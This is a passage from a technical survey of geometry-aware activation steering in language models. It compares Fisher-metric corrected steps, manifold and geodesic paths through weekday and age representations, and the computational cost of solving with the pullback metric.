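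In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, FishBack's advantage held at every layer, and the correlation at the deepest layer was −0.41. Wang and colleagues do not explain the negative value, but note that it comes from only 28 cases. The condition number barely changes with depth in this model, so they would not expect the gain to disappear at deeper layers.

FishBack's fixed proportions may also contribute to the loss. In the larger models, the solved direction typically lies 30° to 35° from q at the deepest layers and 45° to 47° at the earliest layers tested. FishBack uses 60° at every layer, so it overshoots most where its advantage disappears. Steering along the solved direction instead would show how much of the loss comes from the overshoot.

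Picozzi steered along the solved direction and found that the corrected step's advantage shrinks with depth but does not vanish. Averaged over 11 models, the flat step changed the output 11.8 times as much as the corrected step a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1 times as much halfway through, and 6.6 times as much three quarters of the way through. The advantage was smaller at three quarters than at one quarter in every model.

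### Predicting the advantage before steering

Picozzi's test asks whether the metric can predict the size of the advantage in each case, using only information from before the intervention. For a step in direction u, the output change per squared unit of progress toward the objective is

Π_G(u) = uᵀGu / (qᵀu)²,

leaving out a constant factor of ½. The predicted advantage is the value for the flat step divided by the value for the damped corrected step:

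R_pred = Π_G(q) / Π_G((G + αI)⁻¹q).

Damping affects the formula only by changing the direction of the corrected step. The formula uses the undamped G for both output changes because the undamped G approximates the KL divergence. In the three-token example, R_pred is 1.33 when α is 1% of the largest eigenvalue and 1.29 when α = 0.1. As α grows, the corrected step turns toward q and R_pred approaches 1.

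The objective is the log-odds of one continuation over another, and q is its gradient. Picozzi tested 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using three objectives, three layer depths and 12 contexts per objective. For each of the 1,188 combinations, Picozzi adjusted the two steps until they changed the objective equally, at three different sizes of change, and measured the KL divergence each caused. In 3,515 of the 3,564 planned comparisons, both steps produced the required change with enough numerical precision to meet the criteria.

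The measured advantage was typically 0.967 times the predicted one, with a 95% interval of 0.957 to 0.975. Across cases, the measured advantage rose almost in proportion to the predicted one, with a slope of 0.982 on logarithmic scales, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. The formula was not fitted to these results. It overestimated the advantage more as the changes grew.

The formula's match to thousands of separate results is stronger evidence for the theory than an average improvement would be. A method can outperform its competitors for many reasons, but a formula with no adjustable constants should not match so many results unless the metric correctly describes the effects of these steps.

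Picozzi also compared paths of many steps across 216 prompts and 16 models, recomputing both directions after each step. No step could change the output by more than 0.02 nats, and the paths continued until the log-odds had risen by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The total KL divergence between successive outputs was 11 to 127 times as large for the flat paths as for the corrected ones, depending on the model, objective and target. It was lower for the corrected path in all 72 averages, with 95% intervals that excluded equality.

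The accumulated total is the sum of the KL divergence at each step, not the divergence between the first output and the last. A path that moves away and comes back can have a large total but end near its starting distribution. The total also depends on step size, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so splitting every step in two roughly halves the total. The figure of 127 therefore doesn't mean that the final output was 127 times less disturbed.

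### Why Picozzi's ratios are larger than FishBack's

The fairest comparison is between Picozzi's average advantages of roughly 7 to 12 and the ratios of 1.30 to 2.45 for FishBack against its flat-metric version. The flat baseline follows the gradient in both experiments, so the weaker fixed vectors can't explain why Picozzi's figures are larger. Model size and approximation errors don't explain it either. Wang and colleagues computed the metric exactly on GPT-2 Small, which is about as large as Picozzi's smallest models, and still got their lowest ratio.

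The two tests also use different scores. Wang and colleagues count only tokens outside the verb pairs, while Picozzi measures the total change in the output. Picozzi's score favours the corrected step in one respect, because that step minimises the total change to second order. But the total includes the intended change, which both steps must cause, and this pulls the ratio toward 1.

The ratio of the total output change from a flat step to that from an ideal step depends on how probable the compared tokens are. To raise the log-odds between two tokens by a small amount ρ, a step must change the output by at least 0.1ρ² nats if each token has a probability of 0.4, but only 0.0025ρ² nats if each has a probability of 0.01. Suppose a flat step adds 0.03ρ² nats of unrelated change in both cases, and an ideal step adds none. The ratio is then 1.3 for the likely tokens and 13 for the unlikely ones.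 When an objective compares improbable continuations, the ratio can therefore be large even if the flat step causes little unrelated change.

The interventions also differ in size. Going from FishBack's lowest target to its highest raises the concept's log-odds by about 3, while Picozzi's multi-step paths stop at 0.4. The metric describes small changes best, so this difference should favour Picozzi's method.

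Picozzi's results on editing facts suggest that neither the score nor the size of the change is the whole explanation. In 30 edits of GPT-2, each method calculated a change to the activation once, scaled it to raise the log-odds of the new fact by 5, and reused it. The flat version caused 10.6 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens as the corrected version. This score leaves out the intended change and the intervention is large, but the ratio is about as high as in the tests with small steps.

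Two differences in the methods remain. First, Picozzi matches the two steps on the log-odds whose gradient defines q. FishBack follows a probe but matches on the concept probability, and when the probe and that probability diverge, the theorem does not guarantee the least disruptive step. Second, FishBack replaces the solved direction with fixed proportions to avoid slow progress. Its lighter damping on GPT-2 Small may partly cause that slow progress. Picozzi's heavier damping turns the step back toward q without fixing the angle.

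The measured advantage can also depend on the choice of flat baseline. In 100 edits on the larger GPT-2 XL, the step Picozzi calls Euclidean caused 4.2 times as much KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the corrected step. Another version without the metric, which Picozzi calls unpreconditioned, caused only 1.4 times as much. A large ratio can therefore reflect an unusually poor baseline as well as a good correction.

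### Minimising KL and scoring with KL

Both experiments evaluate the corrected step with nearly the same measure that it minimises. If next-token KL divergence is a poor guide to the harm that steering does, the method and the score will be wrong in the same way.

Wang and colleagues answer part of this objection. They consider the advantage proven for tiny steps, and use experiments to test whether it holds at practical step sizes, whether it appears in the off-target part of the output, and how large it is. The proof leaves these questions open because the theorem covers only small steps and their score excludes the verb pairs. However, the experiments measure only a single next-token distribution, and a steered model could keep that distribution nearly intact but go wrong two sentences later.

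Picozzi found little or no difference between the steps in two checks that used other measures. In the GPT-2 XL edits, the corrected and Euclidean versions had similar fluency scores, 3.84 and 3.74, despite the fourfold difference in KL divergence.

Picozzi's results for an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2 show an even larger mismatch. Off-target KL divergence differed by a factor of 36 to 50 between the flat and corrected steps, but scores on a 20-item multiple-choice test didn't differ. Picozzi attributes this to the test, which can't register changes smaller than five percentage points. That is reasonable, but the result is equally consistent with both steps having done too little damage to matter. Halving a divergence gives the same ratio whether it starts at 0.001 nats or 1 nat, but users are likely to notice a difference only in the second case.

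### Targets that a method never reached

FishBack's comparisons leave out every case in which either method missed a target. ActAdd reached only 12.7% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its results there come from a small and unusual group of cases. Wang and colleagues argue that these are the cases in which ActAdd was competitive, which would bias the comparison in ActAdd's favor. This is plausible, given how often ActAdd failed.

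The same rule also excludes FishBack's failures. On Qwen3-8B it missed between a quarter and a third of the targets. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the flat-metric version reached every target while FishBack missed 8.8%, yet all 18 comparisons at this layer significantly favoured FishBack. The KL ratios do not include missed targets, which would matter to a user who needs a particular change in behaviour.

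The selection is most severe for the flat metric on Qwen3-8B, where the ratio of 2.45 comes from 165 of 600 possible cases. Wang and colleagues say that the flat version moved too slowly toward the concept to reach the higher targets. That explanation is puzzling, because a small step along q raises the probe's score faster than any other step of the same length, and they calibrated the step size separately for each method. More likely, the score rose without a matching rise in the concept probability. If so, part of the measured advantage on Qwen3-8B comes from a mismatch between the probe and the concept, which hurts the flat version more.

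### Whether verb endings are too easy a test

Verb forms suit this method unusually well. Each pair consists of two single tokens with a clear difference in grammar, the contexts guarantee that a verb is about to appear, and the off-target tokens are easy to identify. A concept such as honesty has no list of word pairs to exclude from the off-target tokens.

Wang and colleagues reply that further concepts could neither strengthen nor weaken their central result, because they have proved it for every concept direction. The proof is short. Let a = G^½q and b = G^−½q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that ‖a‖²‖b‖² is at least (aᵀb)², which here means

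(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) ≥ (qᵀq)².

Dividing by the right-hand side gives the ratio of the flat step's output change to the minimum, which is never below 1. To second order, a step under a flat metric therefore changes the output at least as much as a step under G.

The argument is correct but too narrow to support the reply. It applies to the step along G⁻¹q, whereas FishBack takes a step with fixed proportions, which can change the output more than a flat step does. The proof also covers only total change. It extends to off-target change only if the concept is separable, which is more likely for verb endings than for most behaviours people want to steer. The inequality also doesn't show how large the advantage will be for a new concept, since an advantage of 1% would satisfy it.

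Wang and colleagues also cite as support that the gain varies across nearly 2,000 cases with a quantity they had named in advance. This correlation holds at the deepest layers of the two larger models but is weak or absent at most other layers. Picozzi's predictions are much better evidence that the theory extends beyond verb endings, since they held across three objectives and 11 models. But each objective still contrasted continuations chosen beforehand, so the researcher had already specified which words should become more likely.

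## What happens when a language model is steered along a full path between two activations?

When both ends of a steering path are fixed, the method determines only the route between them. Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering along a curve through a model's usual activations moved its answers through the days of the week in order, while steering along a straight line made them jump. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) computed paths from the output metric. On two of four tasks, the answers along these paths stayed closer to the model's usual answers than those from simpler methods did. This result is hard to interpret because the comparison varied both the number of dimensions steered and the shape of the path.

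### Steering through the days of the week

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four counting tasks, about days of the week, months, letters and ages. The weekday task has 49 questions, one for each combination of a starting day and a step of one to seven days, and the age task has 909. They steered at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer. They recorded the output as the probability of each possible answer, plus the combined probability of all remaining tokens, labeled "other".

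They then fitted two curves per task. To fit the first, the activation manifold, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each activation's 4,096 entries to the 64 directions in which the activations vary most. They then drew a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer, closed for days and months and open for letters and ages. The second, the behaviour manifold, is a similar curve through the average output distributions. They fitted it to the square roots of the probabilities, which lie on a sphere.

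To steer a model from one answer to another, researchers inserted 50 activations along the path, one at a time, into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day.

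The energy score measures how unusual the outputs along a path are. It is the sum, over the 50 points on the path, of the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), between the output p and the nearest distribution q on the behaviour manifold. The table also shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the behaviour manifold.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line |
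|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line's energy was 2.8 times the curve's. Energy is higher for any path that skips the answers in between. Skipping them doesn't matter if the user only wants to turn Monday into Friday, but the path does matter when steering stops partway, as happens whenever someone picks a moderate strength.

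The two methods also replaced different amounts of the activation. Linear steering overwrote all 4,096 entries with a mixture of two averages, which removed any other information the activation contained about the prompt. Manifold steering changed only the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest. So some of the gap in energy may come from the lost information rather than the shape of the path.

### Three metrics for three kinds of path

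Wurgaft and colleagues describe their methods as geodesics of three different metrics:

- flat: G = I
- density: G = (αe^(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹ I
- output pullback: G = J_Fᵀ g_y J_F + εI

Under the flat metric, geodesics are straight lines. In the density metric, e^(−E(h)) is high where the model's usual activations are common and near zero where they are rare. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, if e^(−E(h)) is 1 on the activation manifold and 0 far from it, a step far from the manifold is ten times as long as the same step on it. A path along the manifold can therefore be shorter under this metric even if it is several times longer in ordinary distance. Manifold steering uses the fitted curve in place of the geodesic and doesn't compute the metric.

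*PersonaManifold* (2026) steers between personas along geodesics that are also based on data density. For some pairs of personas, the straight line crosses a region with no observed activations and the geodesic bends around it, while for others the two paths nearly coincide. The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance distinguishes these cases.

In the output metric, F is the function from an activation to an output distribution, J_F is its Jacobian, and g_y measures distances between outputs. If g_y uses Hellinger distance, the output metric is the pullback Fisher metric up to a constant factor, plus damping. The output distribution includes only the listed answers and a single "other" category for all remaining tokens. If steering only moves probability from "the" to "banana", and neither is a listed answer, the Hellinger distance between the outputs is zero.

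### Working back from outputs to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour manifold, marked 20 output distributions on it, and searched for activations that would produce them. They started from the straight line between the two activations and adjusted a smooth curve to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the actual and desired outputs. They then measured how closely the curve followed the activation manifold, using an R² score where 1 means the curve lies exactly on the manifold. This procedure does not compute geodesics of the output metric.

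| Task | R², optimised path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Matching the path's outputs to the usual ones, in their usual order, thus moved the path toward the usual activations. This is good evidence that the two curves are related, but weaker evidence about geodesics. The search matched a chosen sequence of outputs and didn't minimise length, so it can't show that the shortest path would pass through the same days.

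The researchers also limited the search to 32 of the 64 PCA coordinates, which they had already picked as the directions in which usual activations vary most. The R² score counts only deviations in the few directions along which the manifold's own path extends, so an optimised path could deviate in other directions without lowering its score.

The score for ages may be low because a path with 32 free coordinates generally can't match the desired probabilities of all 91 possible answers exactly.

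### Why the shortest path can skip Tuesday

Wurgaft and colleagues state that steering along geodesics of the output metric produces outputs that follow geodesics on the behaviour manifold. This holds if g_y measures distance along that manifold, but a steered output usually lies off the manifold, where such a metric is undefined. The obvious way to extend the metric is to use Hellinger distance, which is defined for every pair of distributions, but this changes which path is shortest.

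Suppose the possible answers are Monday, Wednesday and Tuesday, in that order, and we want to move from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). On the sphere of square-root probabilities, the midpoint of the shortest route is the sum of the two endpoints, scaled back to length one:

(√0.9 + √0.05, √0.05 + √0.9, 2√0.05) = (1.172, 1.172, 0.447) before scaling.

Scaling and squaring gives probabilities of about (0.466, 0.466, 0.068). Halfway from Monday to Wednesday, the model assigns those two days equal probability, and Tuesday has risen only from 5% to 6.8%. The whole route has an arc length of 1.08. A route through (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), where the model is confident of Tuesday, is twice as long, at 2.15.

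If the path has to stay on the behaviour manifold, it can get from Monday to Wednesday only through Tuesday or backwards through the other four days of the week, so the shortest path goes through Tuesday.

A path of activations is at least as long as the direct route between the output distributions at its two ends. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this lower limit as 2 arccos Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p and q are the two distributions. From Monday to Wednesday, the limit is 2.15, twice the arc on the sphere.

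When the endpoints overlap more, the direct route may also pass through the middle day. Between (0.5, 0.15, 0.35) and (0.15, 0.5, 0.35), the midpoint is about (0.316, 0.316, 0.369), so Tuesday is the most likely answer there. A path can therefore pass through the right days in order without following the behaviour manifold.

The choice of output space also matters for answers on a continuous scale. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered last-layer activations from ones that gave a normal next-token distribution centred on 300 toward ones that gave a distribution centred on 700. When linear steering reached a mean of 500, the distribution was too wide. A geodesic doesn't necessarily fix this. If both endpoints have a standard deviation of 100, the midpoint of the Fisher geodesic has a standard deviation of 213 when any distribution is allowed, 173 when only normal distributions are allowed,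 and 100 when only normal distributions of the original width are allowed. The midpoint with a standard deviation of 213 has two peaks, at 300 and 700, much like the blend of Monday and Wednesday.

Getting the intermediate answers therefore requires information beyond the Fisher metric. Wurgaft and colleagues supply this information by using labelled averages and choosing an open or closed curve.

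### Many paths of the same length

Without damping, an output metric that covers only a few answers assigns zero length to most directions in activation space. The weekday task has eight outcomes, including "other", and their probabilities add up to one, so the metric can have at most seven independent directions of positive length. A small move in any of the remaining 4,089 or more directions changes none of the eight probabilities to first order.

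Suppose a model's output depends only on the first entry of a two-entry activation, so that G = diag(1, 0). Every path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) along which the first entry never falls is then a shortest path, with length 1. These paths include the straight line, but also one that detours through (0.5, 100).

Adding εI to the output metric breaks the tie between paths that are equally short under it. As ε becomes small, the damped geodesic approaches the one with the shortest Euclidean length, so the Euclidean metric still determines most of the route.

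*Activation Flow* (2026) cites a related finding that a model's behaviour doesn't uniquely determine the steering vector at a layer, because different vectors can cause the same first-order change. Along a path, this ambiguity arises at every point. A metric on the full next-token distribution can have a much higher rank, which would reduce the ambiguity but not remove it.

### A learned metric and an exact one

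Oozeer and colleagues set out to compute geodesics of the output metric on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues did.

The exact metric requires derivatives through the rest of the language model at every point on the path. To avoid this, they trained a small network, called an encoder, that turns an activation of 4,096 entries into a short vector φ(h), with seven entries for weekdays and 91 for ages. Training adjusts the encoder until the straight-line distance between two short vectors matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. The learned metric is then

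G = J_φᵀJ_φ + εI,

where J_φ is the encoder's Jacobian. This method needs a list of the possible answers but no label for each prompt and no choice of curve. The training sets had about 1,000 activations per task, and the weekday set consisted of 49 distinct questions in 21 wordings each.

For weekdays, they also computed the exact metric by differentiating through the layers above layer 28. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so they used one fixed prompt to compute all the paths and 16 prompts to test them. Across all 21 pairs of days, the learned and exact metrics gave the same energy, 0.0085. At corresponding points, the two paths differed on average by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints.

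Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the encoder is a faithful substitute for the exact metric on this task. But the two paths may instead be close to each other because neither moved far from the straight line between the endpoints, where both searches began. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how far the paths moved from the line, and Oozeer and colleagues don't report this in the main results or the appendices. Either the ratio used in *PersonaManifold* or Michelis and Becker's comparison of lengths would have provided this check.

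The results also matched at the end of the path, where the target day had a probability of 0.202 and was the most likely token for 76% of pairs under both metrics. These figures had to match because both paths end at the same activation, so they don't help compare the metrics.

### What a frozen metric leaves out

The solver places 49 movable points between the endpoints and adjusts them to reduce the total length

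L = Σₖ √(‖J(xₖ)Δₖ‖² + ε‖Δₖ‖²), with Δₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ.

Moving a point affects this length by changing both the steps on either side and the Jacobian at that point. Oozeer and colleagues recompute the Jacobian at each iteration but treat it as a constant when they calculate the gradient. The solver therefore accounts only for the change in the steps.

We can see what is missing from the geodesic equation. For a path x(t) with constant speed, it is equivalent to

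d/dt (Gẋ) = ½ ∇ₓ(ẋᵀG(x)ẋ),

where the gradient on the right treats ẋ as fixed and acts only on G(x). Freezing the metric removes the right-hand side and leaves d/dt (Gẋ) = 0. In the Christoffel symbols, it removes the last of the three derivatives, −∂G_{jk}/∂z_l. That term allows a solver to shorten a path by moving it sideways into a region where the same steps have less length.

Suppose G = λ(x)I, and λ is very high in a small region halfway between the endpoints. The true geodesic goes around that region. A frozen solver that starts on the straight line never leaves the line, because every step and every gradient computed from those steps lies along it. The density metric has this form, so a frozen solver could not have found the curved paths of manifold steering if it had started from a straight line.

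The output metric G isn't the same in every direction, so points on a path optimized under it can leave the straight line between the two activations. But a frozen solver, which holds G fixed when computing the gradient, generally doesn't settle on a geodesic unless G is constant. Its gradient also doesn't match that of the length it is meant to reduce, so it could stop early.

The discretised energy used for image generators accounts for both effects and still needs only first derivatives, so the approximation saves less computation than it might seem to.

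### Wins on short lists of answers, losses on long ones

The main comparison on all four tasks used the learned metric. The baselines were a straight line and a fitted curve like the one in manifold steering, both in the 64 PCA coordinates. Energies here are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so they can be compared only within the table.

| Task (possible answers) | Energy, straight line | Energy, fitted curve | Energy, learned metric | Final target probability, both baselines | Final target probability, learned metric |
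|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

With the learned metric, energy was 12 times lower than the better baseline's on weekdays and 2.4 times lower on months. It was about 1.5 times higher on letters and 2.8 times higher on ages. All four differences were statistically clear across pairs of answers, but each task used only one trained encoder.

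Oozeer and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. The baselines hardly moved the model on the larger tasks, so its outputs stayed close to ordinary ones. The learned metric may also have become less accurate as the number of answers grew.

A third possibility is that the metric rewarded the wrong kind of path. Under Hellinger distance on the full set of distributions, the shortest route between two confident answers skips the answers in between, and the energy score penalises skipping them. The results for ages fit this explanation. The paths visited only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the fitted curve. Their outputs covered an average Hellinger length of 1.10, and a direct route is at most 1.11, the length between two distributions with no answers in common. So the outputs moved almost directly from one age to the other. If this explanation is right, the exact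 metric should also lose on ages, but Oozeer and colleagues computed it only for weekdays.

### The missing straight line

The method based on the learned metric replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the baselines replaced only 64 coordinates and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Oozeer and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage in reaching the target to this difference.

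The choice of endpoint accounts for the entire advantage in final target probability. The path under the learned metric ends at the average activation for the target answer. A straight line to that activation in the full space would give the same final probabilities, 0.202 on weekdays and 0.785 on ages, without any metric. The final probabilities therefore compare two ways of replacing an activation and don't show whether one route is better than another.

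The energies do depend on the route, so the metric could have contributed to the better results on weekdays and months. Steering along a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would test this. Oozeer and colleagues name it as a direct follow-up, but don't include it in their results or appendices. Without it, we can't tell how much of the twelvefold improvement on weekdays comes from the path and how much from the extra dimensions.

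The paper's comparison of encoders suggests that the dimensions are the explanation. None of the 22 encoders trained on the 64 coordinates for weekdays and months steered noticeably better than the straight line, whether they were trained to match output distances, to match distances between activations, or only to reconstruct the activation. On months, the fitted curve had an energy of 0.1152 and the straight line 0.1116, and all seven encoders tested there came within 0.0001 of the straight line. The encoders' paths may have stayed close to that line. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which solver produced these paths, so the comparison is weak evidence about the solver used in the main results.

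The baselines' weak results are also puzzling. Wurgaft and colleagues moved answers smoothly from day to day by changing 64 coordinates. In the later study, the same kind of curve made the target day the most likely token for only 29% of pairs. The model version and prompts differ, but Oozeer and colleagues don't establish why the method stopped working. The difference in dimensions was also reversed in the first study, where the straight line used the full space and the better-performing curve used 64 coordinates, so having more dimensions doesn't always produce more natural outputs.

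### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve through seven average activations also includes the activations between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether those activations have any meaning in the model in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

They fitted the weekday curve to Llama 3.1 8B again, but steered at a much earlier layer, layer 2, on the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the curve in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28 the change was smoother. The two layers differed in the same way on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used.

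A small move along the curve at layer 2 changed the layer-28 activation 3.7 times as much when made between two days as when made at one of them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues interpret the seven regions of low sensitivity as separate states, since earlier work found that models tend to be less sensitive to small changes around their usual activations, but they caution that this link is not yet well understood. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) similarly describes later layers pulling a disturbed activation back toward a usual one until steering pushes it across a boundary.

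Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that the stretches between days might represent, such as time of day, with late Monday lying partway to Tuesday. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size off the curve, in the direction that separates late from early times, shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours.

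Uncertainty was another candidate, but for sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved from one of the two days toward the centre of the circle rather than around it toward the other day. In ordinary web text, the activations for a given weekday were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

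Tuesday is a meaningful point between Monday and Wednesday, but a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not be. Days of the week may be unusual in this respect because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

Steering along a geodesic would also differ by layer. At layer 28, only a few layers remain, and the output changes fairly evenly along the curve. At layer 2, most of the change happens between the days, so a path along the curve with evenly spaced outputs would have most of its points in those gaps, where Gupta and colleagues found few of the model's usual activations.

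## What does it cost to compute the metric and its paths?

Forming the pullback Fisher metric at one activation of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4,000 passes through the later layers. Methods that avoid forming the full matrix need a few hundred, which is practical for steering a single token. Recomputing the correction for every token of a 500-token reply would multiply the computation by roughly 90 to 240, whereas a fixed steering vector adds almost none.

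### What the naive calculation involves

Suppose each activation has 4,096 entries, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and every number takes up 32 bits.

| Matrix | Size | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| J, from the chosen activation to the last one | 4,096 × 4,096 | 67 MB |
| G | 4,096 × 4,096 | 67 MB |
| Derivatives of all the logits with respect to the chosen activation | 100,000 × 4,096 | 1.6 GB |
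| Softmax covariance, diag(p) − ppᵀ | 100,000 × 100,000 | 40 GB |

So G itself is easy to store, and forming it takes too much memory only if we write out the two larger matrices, which is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues, however, write that forming G would exceed practical limits on memory and time by orders of magnitude.

The main obstacle is time. Computing J takes 4,096 passes through the layers above h, either forward (one column each) or backward (one row each). If we steer halfway up the network, that is about as much arithmetic as generating 2,000 tokens. Forming H takes on the order of Vd² operations for a vocabulary of V and a width of d, as Entesari and colleagues note, which is roughly as much as generating another 200 tokens. FishBack takes 30 steps to change one token, and recomputing J at each step would take as much arithmetic as generating 61,000 tokens.

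These estimates assume that the altered activation belongs to the last token and that the model has cached its results for the earlier ones. If we alter an earlier token's activation, each pass must also process the tokens after it.

Picozzi found that for small models, with widths up to 1,024, forming the matrix and diagonalising it was faster than computing its eigenvalues indirectly.

### Multiplying by G without forming it

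To find the corrected direction we have to solve (G + αI)x = q. Some solvers never look at the entries of G and only need to multiply vectors by it. Since G = JᵀHJ, we can do this from right to left, one vector at a time. With W for the unembedding matrix, the full calculation is:

1. Run the model and record the next-token probabilities p. Carry the gradient of the score back to the chosen layer to get q.
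2. To multiply any vector v by G, first compute u = Jv, the change that v causes in the last activation. Then compute the logit changes a = Wu and the vector y = Wᵀ(p ⊙ a − (p·a)p), which equals Hu. Finally, carry y back through the layers to get Jᵀy = Gv.
3. Multiply a random vector by G several times, rescaling it each time. Its growth gives an estimate of the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. Set α = 0.01λ_max.
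4. Start with x = 0, r = q and s = q.
5. Compute t = Gs + αs and η = (r·r)/(s·t). Add ηs to x. Let r′ = r − ηt, replace s with r′ + [(r′·r′)/(r·r)]s, and replace r with r′.
6. Repeat step 5 until r is less than a millionth as long as q. The corrected direction is x.

Steps 4 to 6 are the conjugate-gradient method. The vector r is the residual, the part of q that the current x does not account for.

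We can check step 2 on the three-token example, where J is the identity. For v = (1, 0), the logit changes are (2, 0, 0), and their average is 2/3. Subtracting the average and weighting by the probabilities gives (4/9, −2/9, −2/9), and multiplying by Wᵀ gives (8/9, −2/9). This is the first column of H, computed without the rest of the matrix.

The product Jv is the awkward part in practice. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes it in one pass, but Wang and colleagues found that this conflicts with the fused attention and normalisation routines that large models use. They estimate it from two ordinary forward passes:

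Jv ≈ [f(h + εv) − f(h − εv)] / 2ε, with ε = 0.0001.

Picozzi gets the derivative itself by running backward differentiation twice.

### The limit of 85 iterations

Conjugate gradients converge slowly when the condition number κ is large, and for G it can be in the millions. Damping solves this. If α = cλ_max, the eigenvalues of G + αI lie between cλ_max and (1 + c)λ_max, so κ is at most (1 + c)/c, whatever the model. After t iterations, the length of the residual relative to q is at most

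2√κ × [(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ᵗ.

For c = 0.01, κ is at most 101 and the bound falls by 18% per iteration. Picozzi uses this standard result to show that 85 iterations are always enough to reach a relative residual of one millionth. They take about 170 passes, one twenty-fourth as many as computing J would.

The limit doesn't depend on the model's width, but each iteration takes longer in a larger model because each pass through it does. The limit depends heavily on damping. With c = 0.0001, the same formula gives 956 iterations. Heavier damping makes the solver faster, but it turns the step back towards q and so loses some of the correction. The solver may finish well before the limit, since conjugate gradients converge faster than the worst case when only a few eigenvalues are large.

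The limit also assumes exact arithmetic. Picozzi runs the solves in 32-bit precision because 16-bit arithmetic gave very different directions. The higher precision doubles the memory needed for a model that normally runs in 16 bits. Full solves fitted on Picozzi's GPUs for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion the calculations with the pulled-back metric had to move to the CPU.

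### What FishBack's shortcuts give up

On the two 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues replace conjugate gradients with a low-rank approximation. They multiply 70 random vectors by G, which turns them towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They build a basis from the results, multiply the 70 basis vectors by G, and diagonalise the resulting 70 × 70 matrix. They keep the leading 50 eigenvectors and solve for the step within their span.

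The paper's estimate for these 140 products is about 280 forward passes. But it also describes a backward pass for each product, which brings the total to about 420 passes. The 30 steps that follow add about two passes each.

Restricting the solve to 50 directions discards the rest of q. The discarded part lies in directions that hardly affect the output, which is where the full solution would move furthest. FishBack recovers some of it by mixing q back in at a fixed proportion. Picozzi's low-rank alternative keeps all of it. If G ≈ MMᵀ, then

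x = (1/α)[q − M(αI + MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀq],

at the price of one backward pass for every token that the approximation retains.

Keeping only 50 eigenvalues on the larger models also changes the damping, which Wang and colleagues base on the median positive eigenvalue. That median is around the 380th eigenvalue on GPT-2 Small, where they use the whole spectrum, but around the 25th on the larger models. The same rule therefore damps the larger models much more heavily, which may be one reason their solved directions lie closer to q.

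Wang and colleagues defend the limit of 50 by saying it is comfortably above the effective rank at every layer they measured. For the larger models this is circular, because they measured the effective rank inside those 50 directions. On GPT-2 Small, where they had the full spectrum, the effective rank was above 100 at the two deepest layers.

Another shortcut is to build H from only the 1,000 most likely tokens. I doubt this saves much, because multiplying by H with the full vocabulary takes about 0.8 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 10 billion for the three passes through half of the network. Picozzi's conjugate-gradient solver does use the full vocabulary. The loss from truncation depends on the text. In Picozzi's measurements of output spectra, the 512 most likely tokens accounted for 90% of the probability on average, and in 94% of contexts even 1,024 tokens accounted for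 less than 99%. FishBack's contexts are easier to truncate, because Wang and colleagues chose ones where three tokens account for at least 70%. Even their GPT-2 Small runs, which are otherwise exact, keep only 5,000 of about 50,000 tokens.

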